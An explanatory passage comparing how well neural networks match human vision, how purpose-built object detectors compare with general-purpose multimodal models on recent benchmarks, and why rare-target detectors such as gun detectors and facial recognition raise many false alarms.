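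One comparison uses recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the primate visual system that is important for recognising objects. Researchers show a network the same images the monkeys saw. For each layer of the network, they fit a linear equation that predicts part of the recordings from the layer's activity, then they use the best layer to predict the rest. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet predicted the recordings better, up to an accuracy of about 70%, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that, more accurate networks predicted the recordings less well.

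For another dataset, experimenters recorded neurons while monkeys looked at different points in the same photograph, then mapped how strongly the neurons responded to each part. Linsley's team compared these maps with hundreds of networks from a public library. On a corrected version of ImageNet, 111 of the networks had human-level accuracy and four did better than people. Again, as accuracy rose, the networks matched the neurons better at first and then worse. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that beats people on the test, matched the neurons no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

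The third dataset came from an online game called ClickMe, in which players teach a virtual student to recognise objects by highlighting the parts of a photograph that matter. The team compared these highlights with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The closest match, which accounted for about half of the variation, came from a network trained to resist adversarial examples. More accurate networks matched less well because they had begun to use other cues, including background textures.

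This is good evidence that accuracy and likeness no longer rise together, but not that each gain in accuracy makes a network less like a brain. The trend lines follow the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy, and the paper's summary describes the likeness as levelling off and "in some cases worsening". Neural scores are also hard to interpret. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) warns that a high score may not be enough evidence that a network works like a brain. If so, a falling score is also weaker evidence of divergence. However, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) also found, using a different measure, that networks trained on richer data were less consistent with monkey brains.

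Hayes and Ford would probably have welcomed this result, since the networks that recognised objects best weren't the ones that most resembled a brain. But ImageNet's test photographs resemble its training photographs, so a network that relies on watermarks can score well on both, and some of the "superhuman" accuracy might disappear in a new setting.

The divergence is also reversible. Linsley's team describes a method called harmonization, which trains a network to classify images and penalises it when the pixels it relies on differ from those that people highlighted. Harmonized networks better predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons, and their sensitivity to adversarial changes became more human-like.

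### Some machine errors resemble ours

Visual illusions are mistakes that people make reliably, and some machines make them too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the fins at their ends. Yang and colleagues report that image classifiers trained only to recognise objects in photographs sometimes respond to illusions of brightness and size much as people do. One explanation is that any system with limited input has to pick out the most informative parts of it, such as edges, so brains and networks may develop similar ways of doing this.

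Multimodal models are harder to test because their training data include famous illusions and explanations of them. A model may say that one line looks longer because it recognises the Müller-Lyer figure and has learned the standard answer. Researchers check for this with images that look like a classic illusion but contain a real difference, which people see easily. According to Yang and colleagues, earlier models nearly always called such images illusions, and newer ones such as GPT-4o still did so about half the time. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) also concludes that models often retrieve a remembered template, since some could match or exceed people on control images but failed when the image resembled a known illusion. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) countered the same bias without retraining by giving the model tools to draw lines on the image,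 crop regions and compare them side by side.

In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tried to separate seeing from remembering. He made 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. Some showed the illusion as usual, some reversed the misleading elements (for example, by swapping the fins on two lines), and some left them out. He then asked two current models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, about the drawings.

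Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time when asked which line was *actually* longer, but usually gave it when asked which line *looked* longer, even after being told in the question that the lines were equal. In Sonnet's best setting, its answers followed the misleading elements for 16 of the 25 illusions, which is hard to explain by memory of the figure alone. But for five figures, at least one model gave the illusory answer even without the misleading elements. Both models answered that they saw the Kanizsa triangle, an illusory triangle implied by notched discs, in at least 90% of the drawings where the notches faced outwards and implied no triangle.

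Watanabe points out that the models may simply have learned how people describe such pictures. He tested only one company's models and no human participants. Still, his results suggest that anyone who uses a multimodal model as a detector should not assume that "does this look like a gun?" and "is this a gun?" are the same question.

Some illusions are useful. People see exaggerated contrast at the boundary between a lighter and a darker area, an effect called Mach bands. Yang and colleagues say this helps radiologists notice faint edges between tissues, and they suggest that AI might benefit from something similar. That seems doubtful for Mach bands, because radiologists need the exaggeration to see small differences in grey, whereas a program can read the brightness values directly. Experiments are needed to find out whether human-like processing improves performance more generally.

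### Retraining networks on human judgements

The most thorough such experiment covered here is AligNet, which Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) describe in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. *Nature* published the work in November 2025. AligNet starts from a task in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) give the example of a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to superficial features such as background colour.

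One remedy is to train networks on human choices. The THINGS dataset contains millions of these choices, but they cover only a couple of thousand pictures. A large network trained directly on so few pictures memorises them and loses some of its earlier abilities. The team avoided this in three steps.

First, they built a "teacher" from an existing vision network. They left the network itself unchanged and learned only a simple transformation of its output. The network represents each picture as a list of numbers $x$, and the transformation turns this into $x'=Wx+b$, where $W$ and $b$ are adjusted until the similarities between pictures fit the human choices. For a fox $i$, a cat $j$ and a starfish $k$, with $S_{ij}$ as the similarity between fox and cat, the probability that the fox and cat belong together is

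$$P(\text{starfish is the odd one out})=\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}$$

For instance, if the three similarities were 2, 1 and 0, the starfish would be the odd one out with a probability of 0.67. The team fitted these probabilities to estimates of how divided people were, so the teacher reproduces human doubt as well as human choices. The teacher picked the same odd one out as people did in 61.7% of held-out cases. People disagree so much on this task that the best possible score was about 66.7%.

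Second, the teacher generated labels for ImageNet. The team clustered the images by the teacher's representations of them, repeatedly drew two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probability that each of the three was the odd one out. This produced millions of artificial odd-one-out judgements on about a million images.

Third, they retrained other vision networks, the "students", to give the same probabilities as the teacher. They penalized large changes to the students' original settings, to preserve what the students had already learned.

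Retraining made the students more human-like. The team collected new judgements from 473 people and compared them with the students' choices. On triplets from broadly different categories, the original networks agreed with the majority of people in 36% to 57% of cases, where guessing would give 33%. The retrained ones agreed in 66% to 69%. An individual person agreed with the majority in only 62%, so the students were better than a typical person at predicting the majority's answer. The students were also less certain on the triplets that took people longer. One of the original networks had placed lizards near plants and fruit, which have similar colours and backgrounds, but after retraining it placed them near other animals.

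The students also improved at ordinary computer vision tasks:

| Test | What it requires | Result after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot classification | Learning each category from a single labelled image, on ten datasets | Better in 32 of 40 cases |
| BREEDS | Recognising a category from kinds of example absent from training | Better for every model on all four benchmarks |
| ImageNet-A | Classifying natural photographs that tend to fool machines | Better for every model, by up to 9.5 percentage points |

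The first result addresses part of Lake and colleagues' complaint that machines need far too many examples. One network's one-shot accuracy on pet photographs rose to 2.7 times its earlier level. The BREEDS result is relevant to distribution shift, which is when relying on shortcuts causes errors.

The gains are easy to overstate. Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025) reports relative improvements of 25% to 150% with no loss of performance, but the paper's one-shot results show no improvement in eight of 40 cases. The paper reports that one model's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose to 1.6 times its starting level. If that was the model that gained 9.5 percentage points, its accuracy rose from about 16% to about 25%, and it still got about three in four photographs wrong.

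It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the human judgements themselves. The student models learned from a powerful teacher, and copying a better network can help a weaker one whether or not the better network is human-like. The team also compared AligNet with a model that lacked the alignment, and where the two disagreed, every participant sided with AligNet more often. But that comparison tested how human-like the models were, so it doesn't show where the gains in accuracy came from.

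*Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) built models of successive areas of the visual cortex and trained a classifier on each. The classifier trained on the model of the second area, V2, handled unfamiliar kinds of image best and also behaved most like people. This is a correlation within one family of models, but like the AligNet results, it fits the idea that some human-like features make vision more robust.

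It is hard to predict whether a gun detector would gain from AligNet. People consider a gun and a phone very different despite their similar outlines, so a network trained to match human judgements might confuse them less. A tumour detector has to distinguish things that most people would put in the same category, such as a harmless lump and a dangerous one. Retraining tends to move images from the same category closer together, which could make the lumps harder to tell apart. Most people's judgements of which lumps look alike are also a poor basis for training a tumour detector.

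### Looking at one region at a time

While AligNet copies human judgements, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025) copied the way people move their eyes. People see sharply only in a small central area, which they move to whatever seems relevant. Most vision networks process every part of an image at once and in equal detail, so the computation they need grows at least in proportion to the number of pixels. A street scene of 900 by 1,600 pixels takes over 1,800 times as much computation as one of the 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits that researchers once used.

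AdaptiveNN, the system in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*, works in a similar way. It starts with a quick, coarse look at the whole image. It then selects a region, processes it in detail and combines the result with what it has gathered so far. After each step it either selects another region or stops and gives an answer. The amount of computation depends mainly on how many regions it examines, so a large image need not take more than a small one. During training, nobody has to tell it where to look, because it learns this by trial and error from whether its choices improved the final answer.

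On seven standard benchmarks, AdaptiveNN needed a quarter to an eighth of the computation of conventional networks for the same accuracy. It needed one twenty-eighth to recognise signs in road scenes filmed from moving cars, where the sign takes up a small part of the picture. In a visual search test whose targets could change between trials, it succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with about 20% for earlier systems of this kind. It also looked at many of the same places as people, such as faces and hands.

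The savings could matter a lot for something like the Bolivian robbery detector, which runs on a small computer beside the camera, but accuracy stayed about the same. The design may also have the weakness that makes people miss the gorilla. A detector that stops after examining the cashier's face and hands could miss a gun at the edge of the frame. Whoever installs one should test it on small targets in unlikely places, since average accuracy could hide this kind of miss.

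### The case for machines that err differently

Likeness is sometimes a disadvantage, because human reviewers can't catch errors they share with the machine. In the earlier table, the second observer is right on nine of the first observer's ten errors when κ is 0, but on only six when κ is 0.33. Muttenthaler and colleagues concede a similar point, writing that human judgement is full of flaws and that perfect alignment with it may not always be desirable.

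Linsley and colleagues add that the unfamiliar strategies of accurate networks may be highly valuable for analysing biomedical images, even though they make the networks worse models of the brain. A network might detect a pattern in tissue that no pathologist has learned to notice. But relying on watermarks is also an unfamiliar strategy, and a machine's differences from people are useful only if it has found real evidence that people overlook. Testing under distribution shift is a good way to distinguish such evidence from misleading cues, because a pattern caused by disease should still appear in scans from another hospital, while the first hospital's labels won't.

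A second machine may be a poor substitute for a second person. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues found that networks with different designs made very similar errors, so two gun detectors from rival vendors might both mistake the same phone for a gun. This may be less of a problem than it first appeared. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* analysed monkey data and found a κ of 0.23 between networks and 0.22 between monkeys. It attributes higher values elsewhere partly to biases in how researchers read out the networks' answers.

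Making a detector see more as people do may bring some of the benefits without most of the drawbacks. People miss things for at least two reasons: the image is hard, or they are tired, rushed or looking elsewhere. A detector that recognised guns by their shape, as a person does, would probably share some of the errors caused by hard images, for instance when a hand covers most of the gun, but none of those caused by tiredness, haste or inattention. The experiments on error consistency mostly measured errors on hard images, because they used short sessions with attentive volunteers who saw each image for a fraction of a second. A school's safety staff can replay a clip for several seconds, but may do so at the end of a long shift. A κ from the laboratory could therefore overestimate or underestimate how many errors a deployed detector shares with its reviewers.

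The laboratory tasks also differ from a detector's job because nearly all of them involve naming an object's category or picking the odd one out of three pictures. A gun detector examines vast numbers of frames with no gun in them, and its operator has to choose a threshold. κ also counts every error equally, so it can't distinguish a detector and reviewer that both mistake phones for guns from a pair that both miss real guns.

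A direct test wouldn't be especially difficult. Researchers could build two versions of a weapon detector like Fernandez-Testa and Salcedo's, one from an ordinary network and one from a network retrained with AligNet, and train both on the same 9,720 images. They would set the thresholds so that both versions raised the same number of false alarms, run them on footage from unfamiliar cameras and count the misses. Reviewers would then judge the same clips under working conditions, and the researchers would separately count the misses and the false alarms that the reviewers shared with each version. None of the studies above did this. In the closest test, Wang and colleagues trained AdaptiveNN to detect pneumonia in medical images and found that the regions it examined matched clinicians' judgements of where the disease was. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to understand the machine,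 but it doesn't show which patients the machine and the clinicians would both have missed.

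## Do purpose-built detectors still beat general-purpose models?

In the most recent direct comparison, from March 2026, detectors trained on their targets still beat general-purpose models at unusual jobs, such as finding abnormalities in medical images or defects in industrial parts. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since then, and they may have caught up on everyday objects.

### How each system gives its answer

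A trained detector such as YOLO, which the Bolivian robbery system uses, can find only the kinds of target on a fixed list. It gives each suspected target a box and a confidence score. Ordinary software then removes duplicate boxes and applies a threshold to the remaining scores.

An open-vocabulary detector lets the user type in what to look for. Its developers train it on images paired with text, so it learns to match phrases to regions of an image. Someone using GroundingDINO, a popular example, can type "forklift" and get boxes with scores without collecting any pictures of forklifts. Researchers usually call such a system a specialist because it only detects things, even though it can look for almost anything.

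A general-purpose model takes an image and a written prompt and generates text. To mark an object with a box, the model writes the coordinates as text, which other software has to read. It can therefore fail for reasons that have little to do with vision. *PointerBench* (2026) tests whether models can point to items on a computer screen. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.8 Max scored only about 3%, mostly because they gave positions in the wrong coordinate system.

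To decide whether a box is correct, researchers compare it with the true box using intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area where the boxes overlap}}{\text{total area the two boxes cover}}$$

If a 10-by-10 box is 2 units to the left of where it should be, its IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. If it is 4 units off, its IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. A test that requires an IoU of at least 0.5 counts the second box as a false alarm and the target as missed.

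The standard score, average precision, also depends on the system's confidence in each box. It ranks the boxes from most to least confident and is higher when correct boxes rank above wrong ones. Suppose a system draws three boxes on footage of two guns, one around each gun and one around a phone. Its average precision is 1.0 if the phone's box ranks last, about 0.83 if it ranks second and about 0.67 if it ranks first. Researchers usually average this over all the targets and over IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. The scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 does not mean that the system found half of the targets.

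### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

*How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) tested seven general-purpose models on about 1,700 photographs of everyday scenes. GPT-4o was bad at writing coordinates, so the team gave it an easier procedure. The model first named the objects in the photograph. To locate each one, the software divided the image into a three-by-three grid and prompted the model to pick the cells that contained part of the object. It then discarded the other cells and repeated this on what was left.

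This raised GPT-4o's score from 18 to 61 at an IoU requirement of 0.5, while Co-DETR, a leading specialist, scored 91. The grid accounts for little of this gap, because Co-DETR still scored 90 when the team put its boxes through the same procedure. The grid had a larger effect when the boxes had to be more precise. Averaged over all the IoU requirements, it cut Co-DETR's score from 80 to 52, which was still higher than GPT-4o's 32.

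Everyday photographs are a fairly easy test for a model that learned from the internet. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) collects 100 datasets of things that are rare online, including X-rays, aerial photographs and thermal images. YOLO networks trained on each dataset scored between 55 and 57, with the smallest less than two points behind the largest. Systems given only the names of the targets did much worse. GroundingDINO scored 16, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored either 13 or 6, depending on which of the paper's tables is right.

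*DetPO* (Gare, Peri and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 20 of these datasets. The table combines these results with earlier ones from Robicheaux's team.

| System | What it had to work with | All 20 datasets | Medical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Names of targets | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| GroundingDINO | Names of targets | 16.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Names, instructions and example images | 23.8 | 2.6 |
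| Gemini 3 Pro, improved prompts | The same examples, used to rewrite the prompt | 26.3 | 3.9 |
| GroundingDINO, retrained | Ten examples of each target | 33.4 | 23.3 |
| Best entry in a 2025 competition | A few examples of each target | 50.1 | 42.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro beat GroundingDINO, a purpose-built detector, until researchers retrained GroundingDINO on the targets. Its advantage therefore came mainly from that training rather than from being built only for detection. But the design of the system also matters, since retraining Qwen3-VL, a small general-purpose model, only raised its score from 11.4 to 13.2. GroundingDINO's earlier training on detection probably made it much better at learning from a few examples.

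Gare and colleagues expected the next generation of general-purpose models to overtake retrained specialists, given equally good prompts. Hodan, Bhat and colleagues (2026) tested several of these newer models on a different task in *BOP-Refer*. Each model received a photograph of household or industrial objects and a phrase such as "the biggest mug", and had to draw a box around whatever the phrase described.

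| Developer | Earlier model | Score | Newer model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | GPT-6 Astra | 65.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 72.6 |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Co-DETR also scored 91 in the GPT-4o study, but the images and tasks were different, so the matching scores don't show that the two models are equally good.

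The test is also limited as a guide to choosing a detector, because every phrase describes something in the photograph and the models never had to report that there was nothing to find. Asking about absent objects can lower a model's score. Robicheaux's team found that, on an older benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.9 when the prompt listed only the objects in the image, but 33.7 when it listed every possible target. A gun detector has a harder version of this problem, since almost none of its frames contain a gun.

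*BOP-Refer* doesn't include a specialist in this ranking, but it reports how one handled the same phrases. SAM 3, which finds and outlines whatever the user names, found nothing for 656 of the 1,400 phrases. The leading model from each of the three companies missed only 1% to 2% of the objects. Many of the phrases require comparing objects or understanding where they are, which is hard for a system that matches names to regions.

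The general-purpose models were also better at drawing three-dimensional boxes around objects, which requires estimating each object's size and distance from one photograph. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 12.4, while two specialist systems, WildDet3D and Boxer, scored 1.6 and 1.0. None of the three had been trained for this benchmark. On driving scenes, specialists trained for the task had beaten GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which again suggests that training on the target matters most.

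### Confidence, cost and testing

An operator can only adjust the threshold if the system provides confidence scores. General-purpose models don't provide them for bounding boxes by default, and Robicheaux's team suspected that this was one reason the models did poorly.

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to write a score next to each box. A better one, which Gare's team tested, is to draw the box on the image, ask the model whether it contains the target, and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "yes" and "no":

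$$\text{score}=\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes})+p(\text{no})}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. For a larger version of Qwen3-VL, better prompts and self-reported scores raised average precision from 11.9 to 19.4, and scoring with these probabilities raised it to 21.6. Google doesn't let users see the probabilities for Gemini 3 Pro, so Qwen3-VL scored Gemini's boxes instead.

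Higher average precision doesn't mean that a detector's scores are calibrated. If they are, boxes with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time, but average precision depends only on how the scores rank the boxes. Purpose-built detectors can be badly calibrated too, but a developer with labelled images can measure the problem and correct the scores.

The cost per image matters because cameras produce so many images. At ten frames per second, one camera produces 864,000 frames a day. Hodan and colleagues kept their test to 1,400 images partly so that researchers could afford to run large models on it, and the same camera produces that many in 140 seconds. Scoring boxes with yes-or-no questions adds a query per box, and the grid procedure for GPT-4o needed many queries per photograph. The Bolivian robbery detector, by contrast, does its first check on a small computer next to the camera.

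An answer can also be useless if it comes too late. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to identify hazards quickly as well as correctly. A model that takes several seconds to answer might be fine for reviewing recorded footage, but it would be too slow to decide when a car should brake.

A narrow detector is easier to test thoroughly than a general-purpose model, although neither can be tested for every possible failure. Its developer can run a fixed network on millions of images and look for patterns in the errors. A general-purpose model's results can also depend on the wording of the prompt, although Ramachandran and colleagues found that better models were less sensitive to it. Results can differ even when the same prompt is repeated. In the three-dimensional test, WildDet3D got the same scores in all three runs, while Gemini 4 Argon's scores on one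 set of industrial parts had a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

Some failures are also hard to diagnose. Qwen3.5, for example, drew its boxes about 4% of the image's width too far to the right. Hodan's team couldn't find a cause in their own software, and correcting the shift raised the model's score only from 3.8 to 8.6.

### What general-purpose models can do that detectors can't

If a school uses a purpose-built gun detector and wants its cameras to look for knives too, it has to collect pictures of knives and retrain the detector. With a general-purpose model, it can change the prompt instead. This is a big advantage when the target is rare or new, or when someone only needs to find it once.

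A prompt can also describe the context. One dataset in *DetPO* labels the actions of volleyball players. A serve and an attack both involve a player in the air hitting the ball, so the player's shape is a poor way to tell them apart. The improved prompt specified that a serve happens behind the service line and an attack happens at the net. With better prompts and yes-or-no scoring, Qwen3-VL correctly identified 59% of serves, up from 22%.

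To write these prompts, the model first describes the target from a few examples and uses the description to search the training images. It then receives its worst errors and revises the description to exclude the false alarms and include the missed targets. After several rounds, the prompt is a paragraph that a person can read and correct, unlike the weights of a neural network.

Models have only recently become good at using written instructions and example images. When Robicheaux's team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro instructions instead of the targets' names, its score on the 100 datasets fell from 13.3 to 6.1. Gemini 3 Pro improved slightly with instructions and again with example images, from 21.9 to 23.9 on the smaller set.

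General-purpose models can also explain an alert. If the explanation for a gun alert is that the object has a barrel and a trigger guard, a reviewer knows what to look for in the picture. But the explanation is also generated text, and may not describe what led to the alert. A detailed, confident explanation of a false alarm could make the reviewer's job harder. The benchmarks above score bounding boxes, so they don't show whether explanations help.

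### Jagged intelligence

If a person can describe a crowded street in detail, we can safely assume they can also count the cars, but this kind of assumption often fails for AI. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses the term "jagged intelligence", which describes systems that are excellent at some problems and surprisingly bad at similar ones. In her example, some models are much more likely to get a simple arithmetic problem about picking kiwis wrong when it includes the irrelevant fact that five of the kiwis were smaller than average.

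Mitchell also thinks benchmark scores often exaggerate what AI can do. The test questions may have been in the training data, a model may fail when the questions change slightly, or it may rely on a shortcut. In her example of a shortcut, a network that classified skin lesions was more likely to label a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because doctors had often photographed malignant lesions next to rulers.

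That network was built for one task, so building a narrow system doesn't prevent this kind of failure. But a narrow system is easier to check because its developers know which task to investigate. They can cover up the rulers and see whether the answers change. The developers of a general-purpose model can't do this for every task its users might think of.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a reason why multimodal models fail at simple visual tasks, such as deciding whether two lines cross. Most of these models translate the vision encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Gao's team argues that this translation keeps what is easy to put into words, such as "a cat on a table", but loses fine details of shape and position. If two different images end up with the same translation, the language model can't tell them apart, however much it reasons. On the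 team's test of tasks that are hard to describe in words, asking models to reason step by step often helped very little.

This argument holds for any detail that is lost, but it doesn't show which details a particular model loses. The rapid progress in drawing boxes suggests that some failures had a simpler cause. Claude went from 1.3 to 69.0 on *BOP-Refer* within a few versions, and Hodan's team thinks earlier models did badly because their developers had paid little attention to the task. Developers may also have redesigned the part of the model that processes images, which is roughly what Gao and colleagues recommend. The companies don't publish enough detail to tell.

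The newest models still perform unevenly across tasks, though their weaknesses are often different from those of earlier models. On *PointerBench*, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 98.8% of the time on spreadsheets but only 63.2% on text. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) collects tasks on which multimodal models are known to be weak. On three of its measures, GPT-5.5 scored 56, 85 and 84, compared with 42, 71 and 65 for GPT-5, but it did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 on the first of these.

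*BOP-Refer* has the clearest example in late-2026 models, which nearly always found the right object in the photograph but often misjudged its distance. A typical object in the test was an 8-centimetre cube 78 centimetres from the camera, and a model had to estimate its distance to within about 6% to draw a reasonably accurate three-dimensional box around it. GPT-6 Astra managed this for 20% of objects and Gemini 4 Carbon for 45%. The task is hard for any system that has only one photograph, since a small object nearby can look the same as a large one further away. But a robot using one of these models to pick up a mug would often close its gripper in the wrong place, even though the model had identified the mug correctly.

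### Combining a detector with a general-purpose model

An obvious compromise is to let a cheap detector check every frame and send only its alerts to a general-purpose model. If the detector costs $c_d$ per frame, the general-purpose model costs $c_g$, and the detector flags a share $a$ of the frames, then

$$\text{average cost per frame}=c_d+a\,c_g$$

If a camera records 864,000 frames a day and a detector flags one in a thousand, the general-purpose model would have to check only 864 of them.

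This arrangement can remove false alarms, but it can't recover a gun that the detector missed, and it can lose guns that the detector found. If the detector catches 95% of guns and the general-purpose model confirms 95% of those, the whole system catches about 90%. The operator should therefore set the detector's threshold lower than usual and use the second model to filter out the extra false alarms. How well that works depends on how often both systems make the same mistakes.

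Gare and colleagues measured the effect of the second step, although they also used a general-purpose model to draw the boxes. When Qwen3-VL reviewed its own boxes with yes-or-no questions, false alarms fell but misses rose substantially, apparently because the review gave some correct boxes low scores. Average precision still improved. Accepting more misses to reduce false alarms makes sense for counting fish, but perhaps not for detecting guns in a school.

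The opposite arrangement uses a general-purpose model to find the object and specialized models to measure it. Hodan's team took two-dimensional boxes from Gemini 4 Carbon, then used SAM 3 to outline the object in each box and a third network to estimate the object's distance. This combination scored 7.3 on three-dimensional boxes, compared with 1.6 for WildDet3D and 12.4 for Carbon alone.

On a more forgiving measure, which gives some credit for near misses, the better choice depended on the images. The combination beat Carbon on three of the nine datasets, including one of industrial parts, where it scored 29.9 to Carbon's 2.3. On another industrial dataset, it scored 0 to Carbon's 71.1. Hodan's team suspects that Carbon may have had an advantage there, because the camera's distance hardly varies in that dataset and the model could have learned it from public data.

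Better sensors helped far more than any of these combinations. When Boxer received correct flat boxes along with readings from a depth sensor, its score on the forgiving measure rose from 22.4 to 79.6. General-purpose models also did much better when the prompt included the true distance. GPT-6 Astra's score on the stricter measure rose from 3.0 to 60.1. For accurate distances, a depth sensor is probably a better first purchase than a more capable model.

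### When each design wins

A trained detector is the better choice when the target stays the same, the images are unlike most on the internet, and someone can supply labelled examples. With only ten examples per target, a trained detector beat Gemini 3 Pro, and more examples should help. A detector is also better when a system must check every frame quickly and cheaply, or when the operator needs to control the balance between false alarms and misses. Detectors had a very large lead on medical images, although clinical trials are much better evidence of whether a detector helps patients.

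An open-vocabulary detector is useful when the operator has no examples of the target, the target has a common name, and many images need scores. It can also be a good starting point for a trained detector, since GroundingDINO learned so much from ten examples.

A general-purpose model is the better choice when the target changes often, when describing it takes a sentence rather than a word, or when there are few enough images that cost and speed don't matter much. The case is strongest for everyday objects. It's weaker when most of the images contain no target, because *BOP-Refer* didn't test that situation. A buyer could compare a trained detector with a current general-purpose model on a few days of footage from their own cameras, most of it containing no target. Burnell and colleagues also insist that benchmarks are no substitute for testing a system on the work it will do.

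## Why do accurate detectors raise so many false alarms?

Nearly all the footage from a school camera shows no gun. Even if a gun detector misjudges very few of these harmless scenes, its false alarms can outnumber the guns by a hundred to one or more. The ratio depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of examined cases that contain a target.

### From the base rate to the share of correct alerts

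Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct. Suppose a detector examines $N$ cases with a base rate of $\pi$. It alerts on a share of the $N\pi$ targets equal to its sensitivity, $s$. It also alerts on some of the $N(1-\pi)$ cases without a target, and if its specificity is $c$, that share is $1-c$. Dividing correct alerts by all alerts gives

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+(1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

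*Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives the same formula from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence.

Take a hypothetical detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.985, and run it on a million cases in two settings:

| | 6 targets per 1,000 | 1 target per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 6,000 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 4,800 | 80 |
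| Misses | 1,200 | 20 |
| False alarms | 14,910 | about 15,000 |
| PPV | 24% | 0.5% |

The detector is equally good in both settings, but the second has far fewer targets and about as many harmless cases it could wrongly flag.

Better sensitivity would hardly help. If the detector found all 100 of the rare targets, its PPV would still be only 0.7%, whereas cutting its false alarms to a tenth would raise it to about 5%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) also concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that looks for break-ins on computer systems.

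The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, here 0.80/0.015, or about 53. An alert multiplies the odds that a target is present by this ratio. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) calculates that at a base rate of 1%, a detector needs a ratio of at least 99 for half its alerts to be correct. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it needs a ratio of at least 9,999. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 could then raise a false alarm on at most one in about 12,500 harmless cases.

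None of this shows up in overall accuracy. The hypothetical detector is right about 98.5% of cases in the rare-target setting, but one that never raised an alert would be right about 99.99%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes the same point about models that are 99% accurate but detect nothing.

Sensitivity is also easy to mistake for PPV. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer that is positive in about 86% of men who have the disease. The 86% describes men already known to have cancer, so a positive result doesn't mean that a man almost certainly has it.

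The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across settings. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for practical purposes but notes that they can vary with the population. For a gun detector the assumption is fairly doubtful, since a building site where people carry drills would probably produce more false alarms per person than a library.

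### Moving the threshold

An operator who gets too many false alarms can raise the threshold and accept more misses. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, measured this trade-off in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It tested the Cognitec software that British police use to compare a suspect's photograph with custody photographs, running 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who weren't.

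| Threshold | Misses per 1,000 searches for people in the database | False matches per 1,000 searches for people not in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds another eight people in every 1,000 and makes false matches twelve times as common. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of this test reports that the software returns the true match in over 99% of searches at the setting police use, but gives no overall rate of false matches. As the table shows, the true-match rate is of little use without the false-match rate.

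The top row shows no false matches in 3,914 searches, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 1,300. At that rate, with one target per 10,000 cases, almost nine in ten alerts would be false. A developer therefore needs a very large number of harmless test cases to demonstrate a very low false alarm rate.

Operators do not always welcome a stricter threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs raised the threshold for facial recognition searches in 2024 to reduce racial and other bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. These figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct.

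A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off. Each threshold is one point, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis. Changing the threshold moves the detector along its curve. A better detector has a curve closer to the top left corner, and random guessing gives a diagonal line.

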